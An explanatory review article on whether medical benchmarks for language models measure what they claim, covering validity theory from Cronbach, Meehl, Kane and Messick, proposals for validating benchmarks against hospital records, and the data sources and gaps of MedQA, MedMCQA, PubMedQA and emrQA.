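# Why medical benchmarks for language models often fail to measure what they claim: data sources, populations and outcomes

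## What a medical benchmark is and when its score is valid

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots) on medical work. An item may be an exam question, a patient case or a document to summarise. The scoring rule turns each of a model's answers into points, and developers and hospitals can compare the total with those of other models. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and most research on medical models relies on them. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years. Of these studies, 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams, and the other 40% used hospital data.

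Most people use a benchmark score to draw conclusions about something else. A hospital wants to know whether the model will be right about its patients, and a researcher may want to know whether the model can reason about a diagnosis at all. A score's validity depends on whether it supports conclusions like these, a question psychologists were debating decades before anyone tested a language model.

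### From one question to a claim about a model

The most used exam benchmark, MedQA, consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Here is an invented item of the same kind:

> A 34-year-old woman has had palpitations, a fine tremor and trouble sleeping for two months, and has lost 5 kg without trying. Her pulse is 112 beats a minute. Her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged and not tender, and her eyes protrude slightly. Blood tests show a low level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a high level of free thyroxine. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Panic disorder (B) Graves' disease (C) Subacute thyroiditis (D) Toxic thyroid adenoma

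The text before the question is the vignette, a short written case that contains little beyond what a reader needs to answer it. The question, which test writers call the lead-in, comes next, followed by the answer options. The answer in the key is B. Graves' disease is an immune disorder that makes the thyroid produce too much hormone.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A program finds the letter in the reply, compares it with the answer key and records one point if they match. If the model gets 900 points on 1,000 questions, its developers publish an accuracy of 90%, and somebody writes that the model has medical knowledge. Alaa and colleagues note that researchers often interpret a strong MedQA result this way.

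That last step involves a lot of reasoning. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that testers write this reasoning out as an argument, from the score to the conclusion or decision, and then check its assumptions. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who test doctors and nurses, describe the later form of Kane's scheme, which has four inferences.

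For a score to be valid, the point recorded for each item must first reflect how the model did on that item. It won't if the scoring program misreads the reply or the answer key is wrong. Scoring is usually dependable for multiple-choice questions, but much less so for free-text answers.

Generalisation is the inference from a model's score on these thousand items to its score on all the items the test writers could have written instead. A person who knows Graves' disease will recognise it in a reworded question, but language models are sensitive to small changes of wording, so this inference needs checking for them.

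Extrapolation is the inference from test performance to performance in real life, and the thyroid item seems to give it only weak support. In a clinic, the woman may complain only of bad sleep. Someone has to ask about her weight, look at her neck and think of ordering the blood test, without a list of four diagnoses to choose from.

The last inference leads to a decision, such as letting the model answer patients' messages. Good performance is not enough to justify that decision. Cook and Hatala explain why using the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is strongly associated with prostate cancer. Few authorities still recommend the test for widespread screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, the result leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. The test is still useful for monitoring a cancer that doctors have already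 diagnosed and treated. Kane later made the general point that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on that interpretation.

Kane advised concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions, because people otherwise collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied this advice to Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all since superseded, in 12 configurations, and the best configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%). They then examined each of Kane's inferences and found that the evidence supported the scoring. Generalisation was uncertain because each configuration had sat the exams only once and all four exams share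 a format. They had no evidence on clinical competence, and therefore none that could justify a clinical decision. The evidence that supports these exams for human candidates does not carry over to models, because a model may have met exam material before and may arrive at its answers differently.

### Criterion, content and construct validity

The usual terms for types of validity come from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The paper lists four types but groups two as "criterion-oriented", so later writers tend to count three. Alaa and colleagues explain these types using the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from 1961 that clinicians use to assess the severity of depression.

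Criterion validity is how well the score predicts or matches an outside result. For the Beck inventory, that result could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time (concurrent validity) or something that happens later (predictive validity). In 2015, for instance, Green and colleagues examined whether answers to its suicide question were associated with later attempts and deaths. For MedQA, the natural criterion is a model's accuracy on real patients.

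The best defence of exam questions also rests on criterion validity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a great deal about what the block test predicts. Likewise, it would not matter that doctors never pick from four options if exam scores predicted accuracy in the clinic. Whether they do has to be tested empirically, because it can't be judged from how the questions look.

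The criterion may itself be poor. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they gained some trust in the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. The readings then proved so much more regular that nobody would now correct a thermometer by feel. A diagnosis in a hospital record is a doctor's judgement and can be wrong. So if a benchmark fails to predict what is in the records, the fault may lie in the benchmark, the theory that linked the two, or the design of the comparison.

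Content validity is how well a test's items represent the range of work the test is meant to cover. According to Alaa and colleagues, Moran found in 1982 that the Beck inventory captured six of the nine criteria for depression in the American psychiatric manual of the day. It covered sleep and eating only partly and left out agitation. The systematic way to achieve content validity is to define the range first, such as everything patients bring to a family doctor in a year, and then sample from it.

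Many benchmark makers start with whatever data is available. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found that 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets, while another 27.0% took some of their items from them. This can make a score misleading. In mathematics, for example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model will handle larger numbers.

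Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct, which is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as depression, medical knowledge or diagnostic reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweaty palms. It doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Choosing between these explanations requires other facts, such as whether friends rate the high scorers as tense and whether the scores are unrelated to career aims.

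The claim that a model has medical knowledge can be checked in a similar way. If MedQA measures medical knowledge, the models that score highest on it should also do best at applying that knowledge to real cases, though they need not do best at unrelated tasks. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

### Validity as one judgement about a score

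With three types of validity to choose from, a test's author could pick the convenient one. For example, the author could claim content validity because a panel of doctors agreed that the questions were relevant, and look no further. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, thought this was a mistake. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only construct validity and that it requires several lines of evidence. The former types became kinds of evidence for a single judgement about whether a score means what people take it to mean. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, described validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none". Cronbach himself had come to this view by the end of the 1980s.

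For medical benchmarks, the most important part of the theory is that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." MedQA can therefore be called valid or invalid only after somebody says what its score is supposed to show. Alaa and colleagues treat MedQA as a test of diagnostic reasoning in one part of their paper and of medical knowledge in another. The two claims need different evidence, even though the items are the same. A right answer to the thyroid item is decent evidence that a model connects those findings with Graves' disease, but much weaker evidence that it would have found the disease in a tired woman who came in about her sleep.

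The evidence is also specific to the people and purpose it was collected for. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students have reasoned well enough to pass a paediatrics course. Evidence for that use would not justify licensing paediatricians with the same exam. Testing theorists still disagree on whether "validity" should cover the uses of a score or only its meaning. Shepard (2016) takes the broader view and wants validation research organised around particular uses. That view seems more sensible for a score that may influence patients' care.

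Messick also described two ways an interpretation can go wrong, which he called construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation means that the test captures too little of the construct. A benchmark made entirely of items like the thyroid question would leave out taking a history, deciding which tests to order and noticing that a crucial fact is missing. Those are large omissions if the claim is about diagnostic reasoning.

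In the second case, something other than the construct raises or lowers the score. A history test that requires difficult reading lowers the scores of poor readers who know the history. Similarly, a model can lose points for how it formats a correct answer when a benchmark requires a particular output format, as 21.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did.

Scores go up for the wrong reason when the format gives clues or the material is already familiar. In the Spanish exams, García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option got 34.6% of the questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues, but couldn't rule it out. Familiarity is the more serious worry with language models, because the test items may have been in the training data, which is called contamination. Messick gives the example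 of a sight-reading test in which the musician already knows the piece. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test is still measuring something real, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure.

Which qualities of an answer are irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Clear, kind prose is relevant to a model's fitness to advise patients but not to its medical knowledge.

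### The comparison with a clinical study

Clinical trials test specific claims. For example, researchers might give one blood-pressure drug, at a stated dose, to people over 60 with high blood pressure and count their strokes over five years. Alaa and colleagues propose that benchmarks should name a construct, a range of content and a criterion, just as a clinical study names an intervention, a population and a measurable outcome. They point out that MedQA specifies no disease, population or demographic group. Clinical research and benchmarking already share some methods. *Applying the Argument-Based Approach to Validation With Clinical Outcome Assessments* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has adopted the argument-based approach in draft guidance on the measures that trials use to record how patients feel and function.

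The parallel is loosest at the intervention. A drug is something a doctor can hand over, while a construct is something a researcher infers. It helps to ask separately what work the model did and what ability the score is supposed to reveal. Sometimes the second question falls away. Cronbach and Meehl asked for construct validation only where no criterion or range of content was adequate by itself, and a claim that doctors at one hospital sign a model's discharge letters without changes needs a count, with no theory of ability behind it. Most claims about medical models are broader than that, so there are four things to ask about a benchmark:

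- Which population? This means the patients, users or queries to which the score should apply. The thyroid item has one patient, whom its author made up to be typical.
- Which clinical task? A task has a user, inputs and a purpose. Here the model chooses among four diagnoses after someone else has done the examination and the blood tests, and no one is waiting for the answer.
- Which construct? It could be medical knowledge or diagnostic reasoning, and the item itself doesn't settle which.
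- Which outcome? The outcome is the result that matters in care, such as a right decision or a patient's health. Most benchmarks score a proxy outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for it. In the thyroid item, a match between two letters stands in for a woman getting the right treatment.

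## Four views on how medical models should be tested

Nearly everyone who writes about medical benchmarks agrees that matching an answer key is not as good as a patient getting the right treatment, but they disagree on what to do about it. Some researchers defend shared tests, including exams, because everyone can use them. Others would check each benchmark against hospital records before using it to rank models. Still others would replace exams with realistic clinical work. More recently, a group at Carnegie Mellon and New York University has argued that even an excellent benchmark misses part of the problem, because it can't measure what people do with a model's answer.

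### The case for shared tests

The general argument for benchmarks comes from outside medicine. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that a research field speeds up when its researchers adopt three practices together: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun exactly, and competing on public challenges, each with a fixed dataset, a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard. They can then repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see whether the score goes up. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. He thinks it explains AI's progress better than any single invention does, and he finds progress notably slower in fields with only one or two of the practices.

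A student can download an exam benchmark and start checking a company's claim the same afternoon. Clinical research is harder because privacy rules keep patient records inside hospitals and few researchers can install a model in a clinic. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, adds that benchmarks expose failures early and track progress over time.

A benchmark may also identify the better model even when its items are unrepresentative. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition models in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image sets too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping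 the size the same. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The models' accuracies, however, differed even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are mainly good for rankings. This would support the use of medical exam questions, since they would not need to resemble clinical work.

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google (2023) argue that answering a medical question well requires understanding the context, recalling the right knowledge and reasoning with it. They assembled seven sets of questions from exams, medical research and the public's health queries. Their model Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA's questions correctly, 17 points above the previous best, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% a few months later. Both results are now out of date. In *An evidence-traceable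 benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines to ten recent models, and the lowest scorer got 311 right.

Competence also requires knowledge. A model that can't identify which drugs are dangerous in pregnancy can't safely advise a pregnant woman, however well it converses. On this argument, a low exam score is a good reason to reject a model, even if a high score is not enough to accept one. Licensing exams similarly check that doctors have the knowledge they need before they can practise.

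The Med-PaLM papers contain some of the best evidence against relying on exams alone. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians judge long answers to 140 questions of the kind the public asks. Flan-PaLM held the record on MedQA, but only 61.9% of its answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by clinicians. The judges thought 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians' answers. Tuning the model on a few example answers produced Med-PaLM, which did about as well as the clinicians on both measures.

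Singhal and colleagues pointed out that multiple-choice questions are easier than clinical work, partly because experts choose cases with a generally preferred answer, which not every medical decision has. They called for benchmarks that reflect real clinical workflows. They acknowledged that only one clinician had rated each answer and that all their questions were in English.

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) evaluated the later model, Med-PaLM 2, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They called multiple-choice benchmarks "a useful measure of the knowledge encoded" in models, but thought that judging usefulness in the clinic required human evaluation. Physicians compared the model's answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians, and preferred the model's on eight of nine qualities. Singhal and colleagues noted that the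 evaluation included no back-and-forth conversation, that nobody had formally validated the rating rubric, and that the physicians who wrote the competing answers had no particular patient or setting in mind. They also noted that the model's answers were longer, which may have helped the model. On the smaller set of 140 questions, the median length was 794 characters for the model's answers and 337.5 for the physicians'. Singhal and colleagues therefore did not claim that their results would hold in every setting.

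### Validating benchmarks before ranking models

Alaa and colleagues accept most of the argument about friction. They agree that progress in computer vision would probably not have happened without ImageNet, and they expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. But they object that researchers usually publish a benchmark, rank models on it and argue later about what the ranking means. They want researchers to first establish what the benchmark measures.

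In their plan, a benchmark comes with an explicit claim, for example that it measures diagnostic reasoning, and hospitals check the claim against their own records. For the thyroid item, a hospital could look for patients whose doctors had diagnosed Graves' disease. It would then run several models on the exam question and on the notes of those patients, and see whether the models that chose the right letter also reached the right diagnosis from the notes. Over a whole benchmark, this gives several possible validation scores:

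- how often a model that answers a question correctly is also right about the matching patients
- how closely the models' ranking on the benchmark agrees with their ranking on real cases
- how much of the illness and the clinical work in the hospital's records the benchmark covers.

The hospital sends researchers only these scores and keeps the records, which matters because many hospitals won't share records for fear of breaking privacy law. Alaa and colleagues tried the method with one medical centre's records and found that MedQA was a weak predictor, though they offer the experiment only as a proof of concept.

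A leaderboard would rank benchmarks by their validation scores, as existing leaderboards rank models. The most thoroughly validated benchmarks would rank highest, and model leaderboards would give them priority. Researchers would then have a reason to compete for validation by as many hospitals as possible. A developer could choose benchmarks endorsed by the health systems it hopes to sell to, so a company building a tool for rural clinics would not have to rely on a benchmark that only big-city teaching hospitals had checked.

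Testing models directly on medical records instead of using a benchmark raises privacy problems. Alaa and colleagues point out that somebody also has to choose the cases, the task and the scoring, and those choices need validating too. They see similar problems with other alternatives. Measuring a model's effect on clinical decisions usually means installing it in a health system, which most researchers can't do. A simulated patient is another constructed test, so it also needs evidence that it measures the right thing.

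The plan has practical difficulties. Hospitals need secure access to the models, although *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that clinicians at a growing number of institutions can already query patient records through secure language models. Comparing rankings also takes many models. Zhao and colleagues ranked ten models on standardised cases and on cases built from real laboratory reports, and found a rank correlation of 0.19 between the two (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.51 to 0.73, so ten models were too few to show whether the rankings broadly agreed or conflicted. A hospital that tested seven or eight models would learn even less from comparing their rankings.

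Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. They argue that even a benchmark with good criterion validity can't replace testing a model where it will be used, because patients, treatment protocols and the meaning of benefit differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model sold by the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model scored 0.63 for separating patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was far below the advertised performance.

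But local testing requires money and expertise. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often than rural ones and those serving deprived areas. A leaderboard of benchmarks would probably have the same imbalance, with most validation scores coming from large academic centres. For conditions too rare for one hospital to study, Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar institutions pool their validation data, an idea close to that of Alaa and colleagues.

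In *A Living Benchmark*, nineteen physicians checked a program that writes questions and answers from real, de-identified patient records. Researchers can then rerun the program on new patients' records without another check, which keeps the benchmark current and guards against contamination. This saves clinicians a lot of time, but it depends on the program working as well on later records as on the ones the physicians saw.

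### Testing models on clinical work

Other critics think exams are the wrong material to validate, because a clinician has to combine information as it arrives, live with uncertainty about the diagnosis and make decisions over days or weeks. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* calls exam questions tempting because they are readily available, standardised and easy to score.

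In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) argue that models should be assessed as doctors are, on both knowledge and practical skills. No practice would hire a junior doctor on excellent exam results alone. Medical students in the United Kingdom must pass a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a separate assessment of clinical and professional skills, in which they respond to situations from practice.

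They object that a single accuracy figure doesn't show how a model fails and doesn't predict its performance on a new kind of task. GPT-4, for instance, passed Japan's medical licensing exams in 2023, but language models taking those exams sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. A model that makes a few dangerous mistakes can get the same score as one that makes a few harmless ones.

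Sun and colleagues would choose the ability first and then a form of assessment that suits it. An exam can hardly measure empathy, so they suggest that an actor play someone with tragic news and talk to the model. Patient actors and specialists have already rated Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE in a similar test, using rubrics based partly on the British skills assessment. Contamination is less of a problem in such conversations because they have no standard answers to memorise. But they require human raters, and researchers must check that the raters agree with one another.

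As models begin to act as agents, carrying out several steps on their own, researchers have started testing them in the software that hospitals use. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 long tasks drawn from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, covering 21 specialties. The agent works in a working electronic record system, where it may have to find results, place an order, prescribe a drug and document a plan. This kind of benchmark can check whether the agent changed the record correctly, while a written answer can only describe the intended actions. Other benchmarks that aim for realism include HealthBench, which grades health conversations using physicians' rubrics, and MedHELM, which covers many kinds of medical task.

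This approach requires less inference from test results to performance on the job. A hospital would clearly care whether an agent can order the right blood test, even without a theory of diagnostic reasoning. But there are too many clinical tasks to test them all, so Sun and colleagues propose looking for abilities that many tasks share. They cite Burnell and colleagues, who found in 2023 that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variance in models' performance on 27 general tasks. If medical tasks have a similar structure, results on some of them could predict results on others. Sun and colleagues warn, though, that abilities defined for humans may not correspond neatly to those of models.

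### Assumptions that no benchmark can test

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) say they think that even a benchmark built from real patients' messages, with realistic conversations and careful grading, would fail to predict what happens when people use the model. They still regard benchmarks as necessary. They attribute the failure to assumptions about how people will use a model, rather than to poor design. Every benchmark rests on such assumptions, and its designers usually leave them unstated. Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions into two kinds, according to the data needed to test them.

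Task assumptions are about whether the benchmark resembles the conditions of use. Its designers may have assumed that users write like doctors or put everything into one message. Researchers can test such assumptions with conversation data alone, by comparing real exchanges with those in the benchmark. Formally, the assumption is that prompt-response pairs from the benchmark have the same distribution as those from real use. Better benchmarks can fix failures of this kind.

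Outcome assumptions concern whether a benchmark's score tracks the outcome that matters. One common assumption is that users will do what the model recommends. Another is that a proxy outcome, such as a clinician's good opinion of the output, goes along with better care. Testing these assumptions takes a behavioural study or a randomised trial, because conversations alone can't show what people do afterwards or what happens to them. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a plain-language article by the same team, gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis for a patient who then dismisses the advice. A benchmark would count this as a success, but the patient is no better off than with a wrong answer.

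To find out which assumptions matter most, Raman and colleagues treat the gap between a model's benchmark performance and its performance in use as a sum, with one term for each assumption. They relax the assumptions one at a time and record how far performance falls at each step. The size of each term depends on the order of the steps, so they offer the method as a rough way to rank what to test first. They applied it to a 2026 randomised trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and attributed about half of the gap to each of the two kinds of assumption.

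The same trial provides an example of a BenchmarkCard, a form on which designers record what their benchmark assumes. They fill it in once, without having to foresee every use. Anyone considering deploying a model then notes which assumptions hold in their own setting. The benchmark in this example tested how well models identified a patient's condition and the right next step, such as self-care or going to hospital. The intended use was a chatbot that advises the public.

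| Question on the card | Kind of assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Task | Seven physicians with 24 years' experience on average; three wrote the examples and four reviewed them | No. Patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly. Patients may omit or misreport things |
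| Do they consist of one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. Patients and the model go back and forth |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. The user decides |
| What outcome does the benchmark measure? | Outcome | How often the model selects the right diagnosis or treatment | No. The real outcome also depends on whether users take the advice |

What Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation starts with the card. After comparing the card with the intended use, the chatbot's developers would collect messages and conversations from real users, run the model on them and measure how far its performance fell. If it fell a long way, they would improve the model before going further, perhaps with more data of the kind it handled badly. They would then rank the outcome assumptions by importance and by how much evidence already exists, and run studies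 or trials on the most important ones.

In this example, the developers mainly need to find out how often people follow the chatbot's advice. If people nearly always do, scoring the advice is enough. If they often don't, the developers have to measure people's decisions or find a better proxy. They could also change the service so that people do follow the advice, for instance by adding reminders.

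Raman and colleagues answer the obvious objection, cost, by arguing that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use, and that domain knowledge can fill in where testing is impossible. The first point is more convincing than the second, because benchmark users already do roughly what the second suggests when they judge from experience that people will probably follow good advice.

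Another objection is that benchmarks have worked well in the rest of machine learning, so they should work in medicine too. The reply is that researchers can test a coding model in an isolated environment much like the one where it will work, but they can't put patients' behaviour into a benchmark. Others object that practitioners already know these assumptions. Raman and colleagues answer that knowing the assumptions is different from knowing how much each one affects the results. A doctor may know that patients word things badly and that real conversations take several turns, without knowing which of the two reduces a model's accuracy more.

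Raman and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions, and that they have analysed only one trial. They also say that some assumptions need both kinds of data, so the division between task and outcome is a matter of degree.

### Where the views overlap and where they part

These positions are closer than their titles suggest. The Med-PaLM papers called for realistic workflows, and Sun and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and improve them with the tools of psychological testing. Staged evaluation begins with an ordinary benchmark, and its middle steps produce the realistic conversations that critics of exams have asked for. Alaa and colleagues and Raman and colleagues both want designers to say what a score is supposed to show. However, hospital records mostly let Alaa and colleagues check whether a model would be right about a patient. Even if a benchmark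 passed that check in every hospital, it would not show whether doctors or patients would act on the model's answers.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether exam scores predict how well models perform with patients. The case for exams depends on at least a loose connection between the two, and Alaa and colleagues insist on measuring it. The ten models that scored almost perfectly on Zhao and colleagues' guideline questions earned 18% to 45% of the available points on cases built from real laboratory reports. This shows that a near-perfect score on knowledge questions doesn't guarantee a high score on such cases, but the patients alone can't explain the drop, because the two parts of the test also differ in format, grading and difficulty.

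People also disagree about whether it matters whose cases a benchmark contains and how its makers chose them. If the ImageNot result holds in medicine, an odd mixture of questions could still rank models correctly. Bielick and colleagues think the mixture is crucial, because a model can look successful on one population and fail on another. The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a score. Hardt's evidence is about which model is better, while a hospital also needs to know how often the better model will be wrong about its own patients.

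A realistic case still needs a fair scoring rule, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) finds problems with the rules in use. Some tasks in EHR-Bench, which uses patient records, are scored from the probabilities a model assigns to words, which may disadvantage models not trained for that kind of output. Many open-ended benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and its judgements can be unstable. Raman and colleagues would add that even perfect grading does not test the assumptions about outcomes.

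A benchmark score might stand in for patient outcomes the way surrogate endpoints do in clinical trials, where lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes. Raman and colleagues note that regulators accept surrogates in some circumstances, but only after someone shows that the surrogate tracks the outcome. Few medical benchmarks have such evidence. Testing a model in real use doesn't remove the problem. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a model inside a record system for four and a half months and scored it by whether clinicians accepted its output. Acceptance is closer to care than an exam answer is, but it is still a proxy. In another trial that Raman and colleagues discuss, health workers thought notes written with a model's help were better, but the model did not make them any better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

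Finally, it's unclear whether rankings on one test hold on another. Hardt presents encouraging evidence from image models but doubts that it extends to language models. Language models have trained on different amounts of test-like material, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more of it. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change which model comes first, much as adding a weak candidate can change who wins an election. Zhao and colleagues describe a conflict of this sort in medicine. In 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues reported that general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, but Feng and colleagues found that a specialised tool came first when physicians graded answers to real queries from the point of care.

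## Where benchmark questions come from and what they leave undefined

Many of the scores developers quote for medical models come from a few question sets published between 2018 and 2022. Computer scientists built most of these sets from existing exams, research abstracts and hospital notes, to give question-answering programs a harder problem than the tests available at the time. People have since read the scores as evidence of clinical ability.

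### Exam questions: MedQA and MedMCQA

By 2020, programs had nearly mastered the popular tests that supply a short passage containing the answer. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) wanted a test that required a program to find the relevant passages in a large library and then reason from them. Existing tests of this kind used school science questions. Medical board exams were much harder, and many of their questions were free online.

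The MedQA team collected questions from real exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. People usually use "MedQA" to mean the US part, which has 12,723 questions, with a random tenth (1,273) forming the test set. To comply with fair-use law, the team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option from each US and mainland Chinese question, leaving four. They also supplied 18 English textbooks for programs to search. Two medical experts found enough evidence in these books to answer 88 of 100 sample questions. The best program of 2020 answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

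In samples of 100 questions from the national exams, 98% of the US questions described a patient, compared with 25% of those from mainland China and 31% of those from Taiwan. The rest tested a single fact. Jin and colleagues wrote that the patient questions "simulate the realistic clinical settings". They gave no human score for comparison because the best medical students get almost full marks and the weakest fail.

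*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is similarly built around the two exams that Indian medical graduates sit to enter postgraduate training. About 95% of its 193,155 questions are mock questions from websites and books, used for training models. The real exam questions, some from as far back as 1991, are used for testing. The questions average about 13 words, compared with about 117 in the US part of MedQA, so they rarely have room for a patient's history.

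Pal and colleagues wanted only questions that a model could answer from text, so they removed those with images or tables and those containing any word on a list that included "graph", "map" and "India". Filtering out "India" would also remove a question about the most common infection in India, which an Indian doctor should be able to answer. The mix of subjects is also odd. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that 19.6% of the 6,150 test questions are on dentistry, 6.1% on general medicine and 3.1% on paediatrics.

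### Research abstracts and hospital notes: PubMedQA and emrQA

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes questions from the titles of articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. About 760,000 articles there have a question as their title. About 120,000 of these also have an abstract in labelled parts that ends with a conclusion, so the article supplies both a question and its answer. The model is given the abstract without its conclusion and has to answer yes, no or maybe. For example, one question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. It developed in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the other patients, and the answer is yes.

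Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these questions. One could read the abstract's conclusion, while the other had to answer from the rest. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they couldn't settle. Half of the 1,000 became the test set. Always answering yes would get about 55% right, and a human working without the conclusions got 78%.

Jin and colleagues presented PubMedQA as a test of scientific reasoning, and nearly all the questions they sampled required reasoning about numbers. But a "yes" in the answer key only records what one group of researchers concluded from their own data, which in the statin example came from a single hospital. The correct answer may be poor advice for a patient if later, larger studies disagree.

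In *emrQA*, Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018) came closer to asking future users what they wanted by polling physicians at the US Veterans Administration about what they often look for in patients' records. The poll produced 976 questions. The team added 5,696 questions that "medical experts" had written about 71 patients' records. *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018) describes these writers as eleven medical students. The team replaced the names of particular drugs, tests and diseases with blanks and merged the results, which left 680 templates, such as "What is the dosage of [medication]?"

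A program then filled in the blanks from i2b2, a collection of hospital notes that experts had annotated for earlier research competitions. If an annotator had marked nitroglycerin and its dose of 40 mg in a note, the program generated a question about the dosage of nitroglycerin and used the marked line as the answer. This produced 455,837 questions with answers from 2,425 notes. The program could supply an answer only where someone had already annotated the relevant fact, so just 53% of the question types got answers. The templates reflect what physicians want to know, but the earlier competitions largely determined which questions could appear in the benchmark and how often.

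Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) checked emrQA in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*. Experts wrote their own answers to 50 of the medication questions, and only 26% of emrQA's answers matched them exactly, often because the program that built the dataset had copied a broken sentence. On questions about relations between problems, tests and treatments, 92% matched. In at least 96% of the pairs they sampled, the question and answer shared a key phrase, so a model could often succeed by matching words. When medical experts wrote new questions about notes from another database, the best model's performance fell by 40%.

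### MultiMedQA and what people claimed from the scores

Singhal and colleagues combined seven datasets into MultiMedQA, which they used to test Med-PaLM. It contains MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, three sets of questions from the public, and six subjects from MMLU, a general benchmark of exam questions. Some MMLU questions have little to do with patients. One in the college medicine subject asks for the main factors determining success in sport. Singhal and colleagues said that existing benchmarks cover only part of medical knowledge, and that combining them allows a deeper evaluation than multiple-choice accuracy does.

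| Dataset | Population its makers described | Task for the model | What they said it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Doctors taking board exams; no patient population | Choose one of four answers, with textbooks to search | Professional knowledge and reasoning in several steps |
| MedMCQA | Indian graduates taking entrance exams; no patient population | Choose among four answers | Professional knowledge and more than ten types of reasoning |
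| PubMedQA | Research articles with questions as titles | Answer yes, no or maybe from an abstract without its conclusion | Scientific reasoning, especially about numbers |
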